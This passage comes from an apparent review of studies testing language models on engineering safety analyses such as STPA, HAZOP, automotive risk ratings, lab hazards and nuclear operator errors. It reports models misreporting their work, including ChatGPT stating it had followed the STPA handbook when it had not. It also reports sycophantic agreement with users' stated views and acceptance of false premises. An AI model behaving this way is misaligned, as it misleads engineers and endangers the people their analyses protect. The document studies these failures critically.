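Early models also tended to depart from the method. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the whole system, whereas ordinary engineering documents often use the word for a broken part. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) prints a chat log in which the user uploads the *STPA Handbook* and asks for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT's list begins with a malfunction of the thermal control system and continues with many similar entries, none of which fits the handbook's definition. A tree that starts from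 such a list will contain few of the accidents STPA is meant to find, which are those in which every part works.

Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found the same problems with ChatGPT and Gemini. They tested both models on STPA and the functional resonance analysis method, which looks at how normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause an accident. Neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or built properly on its own earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is serious in STPA because each step depends on the one before. If the last step ignores a controller named in the second, the scenarios no longer cover what that controller does. A program can largely prevent this by inserting each finished step into the next request, as the tool by Tetteh and colleagues does.

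### Car hazards and the models of 2026

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a test of newer models. Its benchmark covers hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers take a malfunction and a driving situation, describe what would happen, and rate its severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the driver or others could avoid harm). A table in the standard converts these ratings into a safety level from A, the least demanding, to D, or into "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

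The benchmark contains 3,000 cases from real industrial projects, all involving a car that produces unrequested drive force. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were tested on 1,000 of the cases, with three solved examples in each prompt.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazards but rate them badly. Their own scores for the hazard descriptions are weaker than that conclusion suggests. A judge model compared each description with the experts' version on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.97 for naming the people at risk, 0.63 for the physical consequence and 0.20 for the causal chain in its driving situation, and no model scored higher than 0.20 on the causal chain. Naming the people is easy, because a car that lurches forward endangers whoever is in it or near it. A consequence tree needs the causal chain, which was the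 weakest part by far.

Missing context explains some of this. In one example, the experts wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 meters ahead. The model wrote that it accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. The input included the 33 meters, so the model should have kept them, and it added the word "straight" itself. But the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention the hill. If the prompt didn't either, the judge penalized the model for leaving out a detail it wasn't given.

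The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs, with correlations mostly between 0.8 and 0.95. The judge and the engineers therefore rank answers similarly, but the judge could still be consistently stricter. This makes the 0.20 score more useful for comparing models than as an absolute grade.

The ratings can be scored without a judge because the experts' answers are fixed categories. Wu and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. They also wrote a few simple rules as a baseline. For severity, the rules give the top rating whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise base the rating on the difference in speed. They ran each of the nine models with two kinds of prompt, for 18 setups.

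| Rating | Simple rules | Best model | Setups that did worse than the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| Safety level | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

These are poor results. The experts used four safety levels in these cases (QM, A, B and C), so random guessing among them would average no more than 0.25. GPT-5.5, the best model on this measure, scored 0.261.

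Much of the error came from rating controllability. In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 kilometers an hour while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 meters ahead. The experts judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision, which gives level B. The model got the exposure and severity right but rated the situation as very hard to control, which gives level D. Overrating a hazard is expensive but errs on the safe side. Underrating one is more dangerous, and it became much more common when the prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer. Across all nine models, the share of level A to C cases rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%, and for level C alone it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. With that prompt, a program that pruned every QM branch would delete about two in five of the cases that the experts thought needed safety measures.

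Some of the gap may reflect company practice. Ratings of how often a car meets a pedestrian on a wet urban road depend partly on the statistics and conventions a company uses, and three examples can't cover all of those. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries, but they were checking existing labels, which is easier than rating a case from scratch. A second team of engineers given only the models' input might also score well below 1. Until someone runs that test, nobody knows how much of the gap between 0.261 and 1 a good engineer could close.

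The benchmark also covers only one malfunction and no Anthropic models, and stronger models have appeared since. Nobody seems to have repeated the HAZOP or FMEA comparisons with models of this generation. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared model-written hazard analyses and safety goals with those of experienced engineers, and recommended using the models to help with documentation and knowledge transfer, but not to replace engineers.

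### Laboratories and sensor readings

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduces LabSafety Bench, which directly tests consequence prediction, along with hazard identification and risk assessment. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. None of the 19 models tested scored above 70% on hazard identification. Commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage on the open-ended tasks. Generating a consequence tree is also open-ended, so a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can do it reliably. The researchers also found inconsistent reasoning across similar scenarios, according to the trade publication Lab Manager.

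Accidents often need several causes, each of them minor. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested whether models notice when several readings are high at once but each is below its limit. For substances that harm the body in similar ways, occupational hygienists divide each concentration C by its limit L and add the results:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

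A total (E) above 1 is a reason for concern. In one of Iqbal's scenarios, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine dust and organic vapors are at 80%, 82%, 80% and 81% of their limits, so E is 3.23. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B typically compared each reading only with its own limit and classified the room as safe. All five almost always detected the problem when a single sensor was over its limit.

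The paper says the models "consistently" gave no warning, but its tables support this less clearly. DeepSeek scored 0.592 for recommending the right actions when several readings were high, so it must often have suggested something useful, such as ventilation. It scored 0.208 on whether the situation called for precautions when several readings were high, and 0.217 when one reading was over the limit. The scoring for that question was so strict that it gave little credit even in the obvious cases.

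The expected answers are also questionable. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying oxygen, while dust irritates the lungs, so adding the two together isn't clearly justified. Iqbal also says the US agency NIOSH considers carbon monoxide immediately dangerous at 70 parts per million, but NIOSH's figure is 1,200. He recommends having a certified hygienist check the answers.

A model that checks each condition separately will miss branches that require two partial failures at once, such as a weak pump and a partly blocked filter. If a formula exists for the combined effect, ordinary code can calculate it. If not, the user can ask the model about pairs of degraded parts, though n parts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for a system of 20.

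### Operator errors at a nuclear plant

Human reliability analysis identifies the operator errors that matter in an accident and estimates how likely they are. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.1 on the rupture of a steam generator tube, which lets reactor coolant leak into the steam system. The model wrote two versions of the accident, a simple one and one with several more failures and fewer staff. It then analyzed both with IDHEAS-ECA, an NRC method, and two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

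The accidents were technically coherent. In the complex version, a steam valve sticks open, and the operators can tell from the position indicator and the noise. The analysis was weaker. It omitted the narrative, timeline and task breakdown that the method requires before anyone looks for errors. It also used the category "teamwork", which isn't in the method, and named the dominant failure modes without the calculations needed to identify them.

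It also divided the operators' work too finely. Its six possible failures included failing to cool the reactor and failing to lower the pressure. The reviewers explained that analysts usually treat these two as one event because operators alternate between the tasks, and that two more of the six belong in the same event. Splitting the event can inflate the calculated risk. Suppose the combined task fails with probability 0.01 (an invented figure). If an analyst assigns that figure to each of the four parts and treats them as independent, the calculated probability of at least one failure is 0.039, nearly four times too high.

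Hildebrandt and Arigi gave the model no plant documents, which led to a different kind of error. In the model's scenario, emergency cooling starts at a pressure of 1,865 pounds per square inch and the main steam lines close at 585. Each number is believable, but the two may not belong to the same plant. A reviewer who knows reactors in general could easily accept both, because only the plant's own documents would show whether they are right.

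### Model errors and missing information

In the steam generator study, the model made some errors because it didn't know the rules of IDHEAS-ECA and others because it lacked information about the plant. The rules are the same at every plant and the NRC publishes them, so a better model could learn them, or the user could put the manual in the prompt. But training can't supply the pressure settings of a plant whose documents the model has never seen.

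Many of the older failures look like errors of knowledge or logic. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 tended to list injuries as failure modes, and ChatGPT gave broken parts as STPA hazards. Newer models may no longer make these errors, much as they stopped producing the wrong fault trees in the EDF study. Instructions can also help. In an adversarial test by Tetteh and colleagues, 21 rules, including a ban on invented facts and a requirement for measurable safety constraints, raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect.

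The vague advice about hammers is mostly due to missing information, and the missing slope in the car example may be too. It is harder to tell whether missing information also explains the invalid HAZOP scenarios. The models had the plant's diagram, but a diagram doesn't usually show how the operators run the plant, which alarms they ignore or what the maintenance crew has bypassed, so a scenario can follow correctly from the diagram and still be impossible on site.

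An experiment could separate failures of knowledge or reasoning from errors caused by missing information. Engineers would have an older model and a current one analyze the same plant twice, first with only the diagram and then with the operating procedures, maintenance records and alarm settings as well. Errors that disappear with the newer model, even without the extra documents, were failures of knowledge or reasoning, while those that disappear only with the documents came from missing information. Resolving errors that remain in all four analyses would require someone who has worked at the plant, or a correction to the reference worksheet.

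In ordinary use, an easier precaution is to have the model list beside each branch the facts it has assumed about the plant, such as "the relief valve discharges to the flare" or "two operators are on shift at night". An engineer can check these much faster than a whole scenario, and one false assumption often invalidates several branches. The list will miss some assumptions, because a model that has mixed up two plants may not list the settings it took from the wrong one. Settings, capacities and distances therefore need a source in the plant's documents even when the model hasn't marked them as assumptions.

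## Repetition and missing branches

Plant documents help to correct wrong branches. They help less with a valid branch that a model could describe if asked but hardly ever produces unprompted. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Anyone who asked only once would think the choice original. Similarly, an unusual-looking branch in a consequence tree may be the model's standard answer, which only repeated runs would reveal.

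In mode collapse, a model repeatedly returns a few typical answers and leaves out others that are just as good. This does more damage in risk assessment than in most writing. Someone who wants a slogan needs only one good answer, but a risk analyst already knows the typical failures and is often looking for a rare one. The case of the rental cars that stopped the ferries would be hard to find with such a model, because most writing about anti-theft devices is about theft.

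### How the range narrows

People write more about common accidents than about unusual ones, so a model trained on their text learns to give common accounts a higher probability. This starts to narrow the range of accounts the model generates, but it can still produce rare ones if nothing else narrows the range further.

Tuning on human preferences then favors the typical answers further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct and checked which one in each pair they had rated more helpful. The raters leaned toward the answer that an untuned model found more probable. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward that a model receives in tuning as

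reward = true quality + α × log p

where p is the probability of the answer under the untuned model and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the typical. They estimated α at 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another. If tuning maximizes this reward, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

p^γ × e^(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the untuned one. Among equally good answers only p^γ matters, and γ is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. Suppose three valid branches have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and γ is 3 (invented figures). After tuning they have 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The program that draws the answer at random would once have picked the rare branch in one run out of 10, and now picks it in one out of 244.

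Preference tuning isn't the only cause, and may not be the largest. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much answers varied in meaning at each training stage of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The study used 15 tasks and 16 answers per prompt. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the untuned model's variety.

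| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while being trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. Switching off its reasoning didn't restore the variety. Some of the loss was harmless because it came from giving fewer wrong answers, which are varied. Correct answers becoming less varied accounted for 38% of the loss on a coding task and 83% on a test of following instructions.

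Varied wording can hide the effect. On a story-writing task, the reasoning version's variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Fifty differently worded branches may therefore contain very few ideas. Not every model collapses on every task, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied, depending on the data. Teams should test a model on the kind of tree they need before relying on it.

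### Do different models repeat one another?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and used embeddings to compare the answers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page word for word. Jiang and colleagues couldn't establish why different models gave such similar answers, but suggest that developers may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote. The Olmo results make the second explanation believable.

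A similarity score above 0.8 is weaker evidence of repetition than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues compared it with scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, and any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. So there is a real excess of similar answers, at two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

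Counting ideas is more informative than measuring similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers, since the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. The team tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

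The similarity between models is one more reason not to treat agreement between two of them as a sign that a tree is complete.

### The same topics, run after run

The Futures Wheel agents of Fröhling and colleagues tended to produce the same kinds of risk. Social risks were the largest group for all four products, from 42% for the assisted-dying app to 78% for the toy. Legal risks came next, and environmental ones were almost absent. The spread of risks over six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal) had an average similarity above 0.95 across 30 runs.

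Fröhling and colleagues reasonably treat that figure as a sign of stability, since a user who runs the program once will get roughly the usual mix of risks. But the figure would be the same if every run had the same blind spot, and it is also poor at revealing a category that is missing from only one run. Suppose one run has 20 social, 5 legal and 2 economic risks, and another has the same plus 2 environmental ones. Their cosine similarity, a common measure for such comparisons, is 0.995. The missing category barely changes the score because the largest category dominates it.

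The evidence here favors the blind spot explanation, since the gap in environmental risks also appeared with other models, though the prompt may be as much a cause as mode collapse. People working alone also produced a narrow range of risks. Of the risks they listed, 86% for the companion chatbot and 89% for the griefbot were social, a larger share than the agents had for any product.

In the HAZOP comparison by Lee and colleagues, the four models suggested a narrow range of safeguards, which leaned heavily toward procedures, such as instructions and checks for staff, rather than other kinds of protection. Gemini proposed the most safeguards, at 1.79 per deviation. Procedures were probably favored because "train the operator" suits any plant, while a relief valve or an automatic shutdown has to suit a particular vessel.

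This distorts the tree, because every safeguard is a branch point. Two procedures that each fail one time in ten appear to both fail one time in a hundred. If the same tired operator does both, the true figure could be close to one in ten. A relief valve doesn't depend on the operator, so a list that includes one is more useful than a longer list of operator checks.

### Comparing the remedies

Repeating the same request soon yields fewer new items, as the saturation curves showed. In the three-branch example, the rare branch would take an average of 244 runs to appear. Asking for a long list in one reply is usually more productive. In the metaphor experiment, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the models' 37 different comparisons appeared only in those answers.

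Zhang and colleagues go further by asking the model for several answers, such as five, with the probability of each. They argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical answer when asked for only one, but that asking for a distribution brings its answers closer to the spread it learned in its original training. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%, which suits a search for rare branches.

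Much of the gain may come from asking for a list, and little from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many possible answers and measured what share of the answers they found. With 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o found 89.8% when asked for all of them, 84.3% when also asked for probabilities, and 68.6% with the prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*. For Llama 8B, adding probabilities raised the share by about one point. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities for the names of US states, they closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. For accidents, a similar match would reflect how often people write about each one rather than how often it happens.

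Raising the temperature is less promising. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p, a rule that drops tokens far less likely than the top one, and 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that no one had shown that min-p increases variety, so this result doesn't rule out other settings. Tests by Banayeeanzade and colleagues give a better reason for doubt, because valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, and a higher temperature moved more probability to the invalid ones than to the neglected valid ones.

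The six persona attitudes in the Futures Wheel program changed the balance between risks and benefits but hardly changed the topics. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared the effect of changing the persona with that of changing the base model. Panels of simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, estimated ten quantities related to ransomware attacks. Estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while those from the same persona on different models (GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1) differed by 4.8. After the panelists had read a summary of one another's arguments, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

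These are differences in numbers, and branches may not differ in the same ratio. Still, the result suggests spending a limited budget on a second developer's model before adding a sixth persona. It also supports keeping simulated panelists apart while they brainstorm, because a shared summary removed most of the variety the personas had supplied.

A second model won't help if the prompt causes the gap. The direct remedy is a prompt that requires the model to cover specific categories. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from a study in which GPT-4 covered many more types of media harm once researchers named each type in the prompt. An "environmental" heading in the Futures Wheel would almost certainly produce entries, though some, such as the electricity used by data centers, might be true of any AI product. For safeguards, the headings could be design changes, automatic protection,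 alarms and procedures.

Real incidents can add branches that neither the user nor the model would think of, and those branches describe events that have happened at least once. RiskLens can find relevant incidents, but its tests didn't measure the range of the resulting scenarios. Incidents also bias the tree toward past events, so it is probably best to add them after a first draft, as the NRC advises for older lists.

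### The price in invalid branches

Every remedy that samples more of the unlikely answers also produces more wrong ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a version of this for temperature. They assume that the valid tokens rank first and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Under these assumptions, if almost every output must be valid, each point where the model has a real choice at least halves the share of valid answers it effectively uses. After ten such points, that share is at most about one in a thousand. In real models, valid tokens don't reliably rank first, so even the first assumption is too generous.

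In the metaphor experiment, the strongest rewordings, which included the persona of a startling poet, cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the share of answers that fitted no clear idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) therefore recommends reporting invalid output alongside any measure of breadth. For a consequence tree, a useful figure is the review time per distinct valid branch. Suppose an ordinary request gives 50 branches, of which 40 are valid but only 15 are both valid and distinct. A request for unusual branches also gives 50, of which 25 are valid and 20 are both valid and distinct. At two minutes a branch, either list takes 100 minutes to review. The second list takes less time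 per distinct valid branch, 5 minutes compared with 6.7, even though half its branches are invalid.

That reasoning holds for hazards, where an invented entry wastes two minutes of a reviewer's time. It doesn't hold for safeguards, because an invented one makes the plant look safer than it is. If a model made to vary its answers adds an automatic shutdown that the reactor doesn't have, with a failure probability of 0.01, the calculated frequency of a rupture drops by a factor of a hundred. Reviewers need to check each safeguard against the plant's equipment list before adding it to the tree.

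Variety is also easier to add at the start of a tree than further along. Banayeeanzade and colleagues filtered just the first two tokens of each answer to allow only valid ones. The variety score averaged 0.40, against 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 with no cutoff, although the scores overlapped a good deal. A tree's steps are far larger than tokens, but the same approach makes sense. The program could propose unusual branches in the first round, and an engineer could remove the invalid ones before the program expands the rest with ordinary settings.

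## How the wording of the request changes the tree

Besides the facts, a request usually shows what the user believes, fears or hopes to hear. Any of these can change the tree, even though the plant is the same.

In the example of the reactor that loses its cooling, a user might ask what follows if the backup pump fails to start. The reactor has no backup pump, so a model that describes the failure anyway has accepted a false premise. If the user writes "I'm confident the relief valve covers this" and the model plays down the paths on which the valve fails, it is being sycophantic. A request for twenty dangers may produce twenty, regardless of how many the reactor has. If the user divides the system into an alarm, an operator and a valve, the model may keep to that breakdown and never mention the power supply.

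Trees based on a false assumption and trees shaped by social pressure can look equally reasonable, but they need different remedies. Removing every opinion from the request doesn't remove a false assumption, such as one about a backup pump. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, also distinguishes between these two problems. False assumptions can mislead strong models too. According to the article *It agrees because you pushed back*, Petrov and colleagues gave ten models false mathematical statements in October 2025, and the strongest, GPT-5, tried to prove them in 29% of cases.

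### Why tuned models tend to agree

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes how people comparing answers often prefer the one that agrees with the user, sometimes over a truthful one. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that a reward model, which developers train to predict such preferences, learns agreement as one of the features of a good answer.

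Tuning can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes an idealized version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of this tuning. In such a version, an answer that earns δ more reward than another has its odds against that answer multiplied by

e^(δ / β)

where β again sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the untuned one. Suppose an untuned model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, agreement earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1 (invented figures). The odds of agreement rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, so the tuned model agrees 88% of the time. Real tuning only approximates this formula.

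*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) reports that, in intermediate versions of Olmo 3.1 32B, a user's stated preference raised agreement by 19 points before preference tuning and by 42 points after it. Preference tuning therefore made the tendency to agree with the user much stronger, but didn't create all of it.

### How large the effect is

The strongest recent measurements of wording effects come from personal advice, debate questions and medicine, not from hazard analysis. Parikh asked 106 models about choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat or two job offers. Adding "I've settled on Luna" to the question "Is Luna the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

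Asking for confirmation, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?", lowered agreement by 7 points on average, and many recent models resisted it strongly. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" but 48 points more often with "I've settled on it". An engineer who tests a model with an obviously leading question could therefore wrongly conclude that it resists pressure, when a project document that says "we have settled on this valve" might still sway it.

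*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested medical questions, which are closer to risk assessment, and found a sycophancy rate of 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other categories. The choice of question also mattered more than the choice of model. In single-turn tests, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average had 67 times the odds of a sycophantic answer, compared with 3.2 times for a model one standard deviation more prone than average. A model's overall sycophancy score is therefore a poor predictor of how it will answer questions about a particular plant.

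Sycophancy persists in current models. *FIGS* (2026), which tests longer conversations, found it in 27.4% of GPT-6 Astra's results and 64.4% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

### Requests for problems

A model that looks for problems will usually report some. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit 32 programs that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 programs and left the other eight clean. They asked the model to list problems but told it that the list could be empty. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 10.0 problems per flawed program and 17.3 per clean one.

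Only 15% of the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something they couldn't find in the program. Many others described real but tiny jumps in the predictions, and the longest lists were for types of program designed to predict in steps. The request seems to have lowered the threshold for calling something a problem, but Liu and Yang didn't try a request without the word, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. The equivalent in a consequence tree would be dozens of branches that are valid but unimportant.

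In the audit, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but the prompt had named three kinds of problem and every planted flaw was one of them. This high score can mislead because the model's ability to find kinds of problem the prompt doesn't name remains untested.

In their Futures Wheel pilot, Fröhling and colleagues asked for consequences, not dangers, but over 90% of the consequences they got were risks. Their prompts may have steered the output toward risks indirectly, because the team adapted the definition of "systemic" from the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, which uses the term for risks. The output may also have been mostly risks because most writing about products such as griefbots is critical. Rerunning the pilot with a definition from another source would help separate these two explanations.

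The team then gave its agents attitudes, but this only added more framing, because the pessimistic agents produced mostly risks and the optimistic ones contributed more benefits. Nobody knows what share of a griefbot's consequences will be harmful, so we can't say that an even split is more accurate than 90% harms.

### The choice of scenario

Economic stress tests estimate what a bank or investor would lose in a crisis. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) used GPT-5 mini to write crisis scenarios for seven countries. Each of the 30 prompts had a different story line, such as an epidemic or a fall in commodity prices, and some requests also included retrieved country profiles or news. A formula converted each scenario's changes in growth, inflation and interest rates into losses for two portfolios.

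Soleimani compared the factors using partial η², which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. For the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, the results were:

| Factor | Partial η² |
|---|---|
| Portfolio | 0.787 |
| Prompt (story line) | 0.261 |
| Country | 0.043 |
| News | 0.014 |
| Retrieved country profiles | 0.000 |

These figures add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of one total. The prompts describe different events, so the 0.261 reflects the effect of changing the event, not of rewording a request. Retrieval could have little effect because the country profiles were similar and the formula used only the three economic figures. The study is therefore weak evidence against retrieval, but it is good evidence that the choice of scenarios largely determines how much risk the analysis finds in a given portfolio.

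The prompt also asked for scenarios that were "severe but plausible". The worst one raised the average tail loss to 1.35 times its historical baseline, while the 2008–2009 financial crisis raised it to 2.07 times. The word "plausible" may have kept the scenarios mild, though a filter also removed extreme ones and the formula limited the losses.

### Coaching toward a known answer

Corrections are part of the request too. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) continued the satellite session in which ChatGPT had first listed broken parts as hazards. He asked whether users must be able to produce the right hazards themselves before ChatGPT will, and in his session they nearly had to. ChatGPT corrected only the mistakes he pointed out and changed as few words as it could. Its replies also stated that it had followed the handbook when it hadn't. After 22 prompts and two hours, it had produced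 two acceptable hazards. Earlier analyses by people had three, and Thomas estimates that a trained person needs 10 to 20 minutes for this part of the work.

A specialist in the method ran this one session, using simple prompts and a 2024 model. Current models probably need far less correction. But a user who doesn't know which hazard is missing still can't ask for it, and Thomas warns that most of the wrong answers would look reasonable to someone without STPA training.

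*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its questioners. The study used ChatGPT to analyze a motorized gate, a driverless transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a printing press. Experts compared its answers with published safety levels, gave feedback and repeated the process until the answers matched. The study reports complete agreement for all four machines, but this stopping rule makes the result weak evidence about ChatGPT.

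An expert's feedback can easily reveal the answer. The required level, from a to e, depends on whether an injury would be serious, whether exposure is frequent and whether a person could avoid the harm. For the gate, serious injury, rare exposure and a good chance of avoiding the harm give level c. If ChatGPT rates the harm as unavoidable, it gets level d, and an expert who replies that people can step clear has given it the correction it needs to reach c. ChatGPT also suggested scenarios outside the answer key, and if these are valid, they are better evidence that it contributed something.

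A fairer experiment would score the model's answers before any feedback, then have the expert tell the model that some of its right answers are wrong. If the model abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones, its final agreement with the expert is little evidence that it is reliable.

### A paired-prompt test

A team can measure framing effects on its own system. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compare answers to prompts that contain the same facts but push in opposite directions. The same idea works for a tree:

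1. Write one description of the system, then make three versions of the request. One has no opening remark, one starts "I'm sure this design is safe", and one starts "I'm sure this design is dangerous". The remarks must not add facts, because a model should change its tree if it learns of a failed inspection.
2. Run each version at least five times, in a new session each time, and ask for the same number of branches.
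3. Run all three versions again with an invented hazard added, such as a frozen nitrogen line in a plant that has no nitrogen. In a separate set of runs, add a real hazard in the same way, so that a model that rejects everything doesn't appear careful.
4. Have someone who can't see the opening remarks match the branches by a fixed rule.

Suppose each run produces 20 branches, and the average overlaps are as follows (all figures invented):

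| Runs compared | Branches in common |
|---|---|
| Neutral with neutral | 12.0 |
| "Safe" with "safe" | 12.8 |
| "Dangerous" with "dangerous" | 12.0 |
| Neutral with "safe" | 11.4 |
| Neutral with "dangerous" | 7.0 |

Changing the wording from neutral to "safe" reduces the number of shared branches by only one. Two runs with the same wording share 12.4 of 20 branches on average across these two versions (12 for neutral runs), while a neutral run and a "safe" run share 11.4. The same comparison between neutral and "dangerous" shows a reduction of five branches.

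Chance could still explain either gap. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the team can calculate the gap for each split. If 40 splits give a gap of at least one branch, the "safe" result could easily be chance. If only the true split gives a gap as large as five, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

On Soleimani's measure of distance, stress scenarios from the same story line differed by about 2.1 on average. Scenarios from different story lines in the same country differed by about 3.0, so much of the variation occurred without any change of story line.

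The neutral version also needs checking. Parikh put the same choices in three wordings, each with its own neutral question and its own "right?" version. Average agreement with the neutral question ranged from 31% to 71%, and the apparent effect of "right?" ranged from −1.4 to −17 points. Repeating the test with two or three wordings of the whole request, or comparing "safe" directly with "dangerous", guards against being misled by a single neutral wording.

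The invented hazard helps separate the causes. If the model builds on the nitrogen line in eight of ten runs under every version, it is accepting false premises regardless of the user's attitude. If it does so in one neutral run but eight "dangerous" ones, the user's attitude is probably responsible. To test whether the model stays within a given breakdown, the team can leave the operator out of the list of controllers but keep the operator in the plant description, then count the trees that include operator mistakes.

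Engineers should check the branches that appear mainly under one wording, starting with the most severe, because a difference in overlap doesn't show which tree is better. If a valid rupture path appears in all five "dangerous" runs but only one "safe" run, that is enough reason for the team to change how it writes its requests.

### Remedies

Neutral wording takes no extra work and has good support outside hazard analysis. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that sycophancy rose with the user's certainty. Turning statements into questions reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. For example, an analyst could replace "The relief valve handles any overpressure" with "What could happen if the pressure rises?" Rewording a statement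 as a question won't remove a false premise, since a question can contain one just as easily.

Hiding the author's view works better than asking the model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how far adding details of race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's yes-or-no decisions. The average shift was 3.85 on a log-odds scale. It grew to 4.64 when they told the model to ignore the details, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Supplying a redacted version later in the same conversation still left a shift of 7.25. Giving the model the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted version helped, and also greatly reduced sycophancy.

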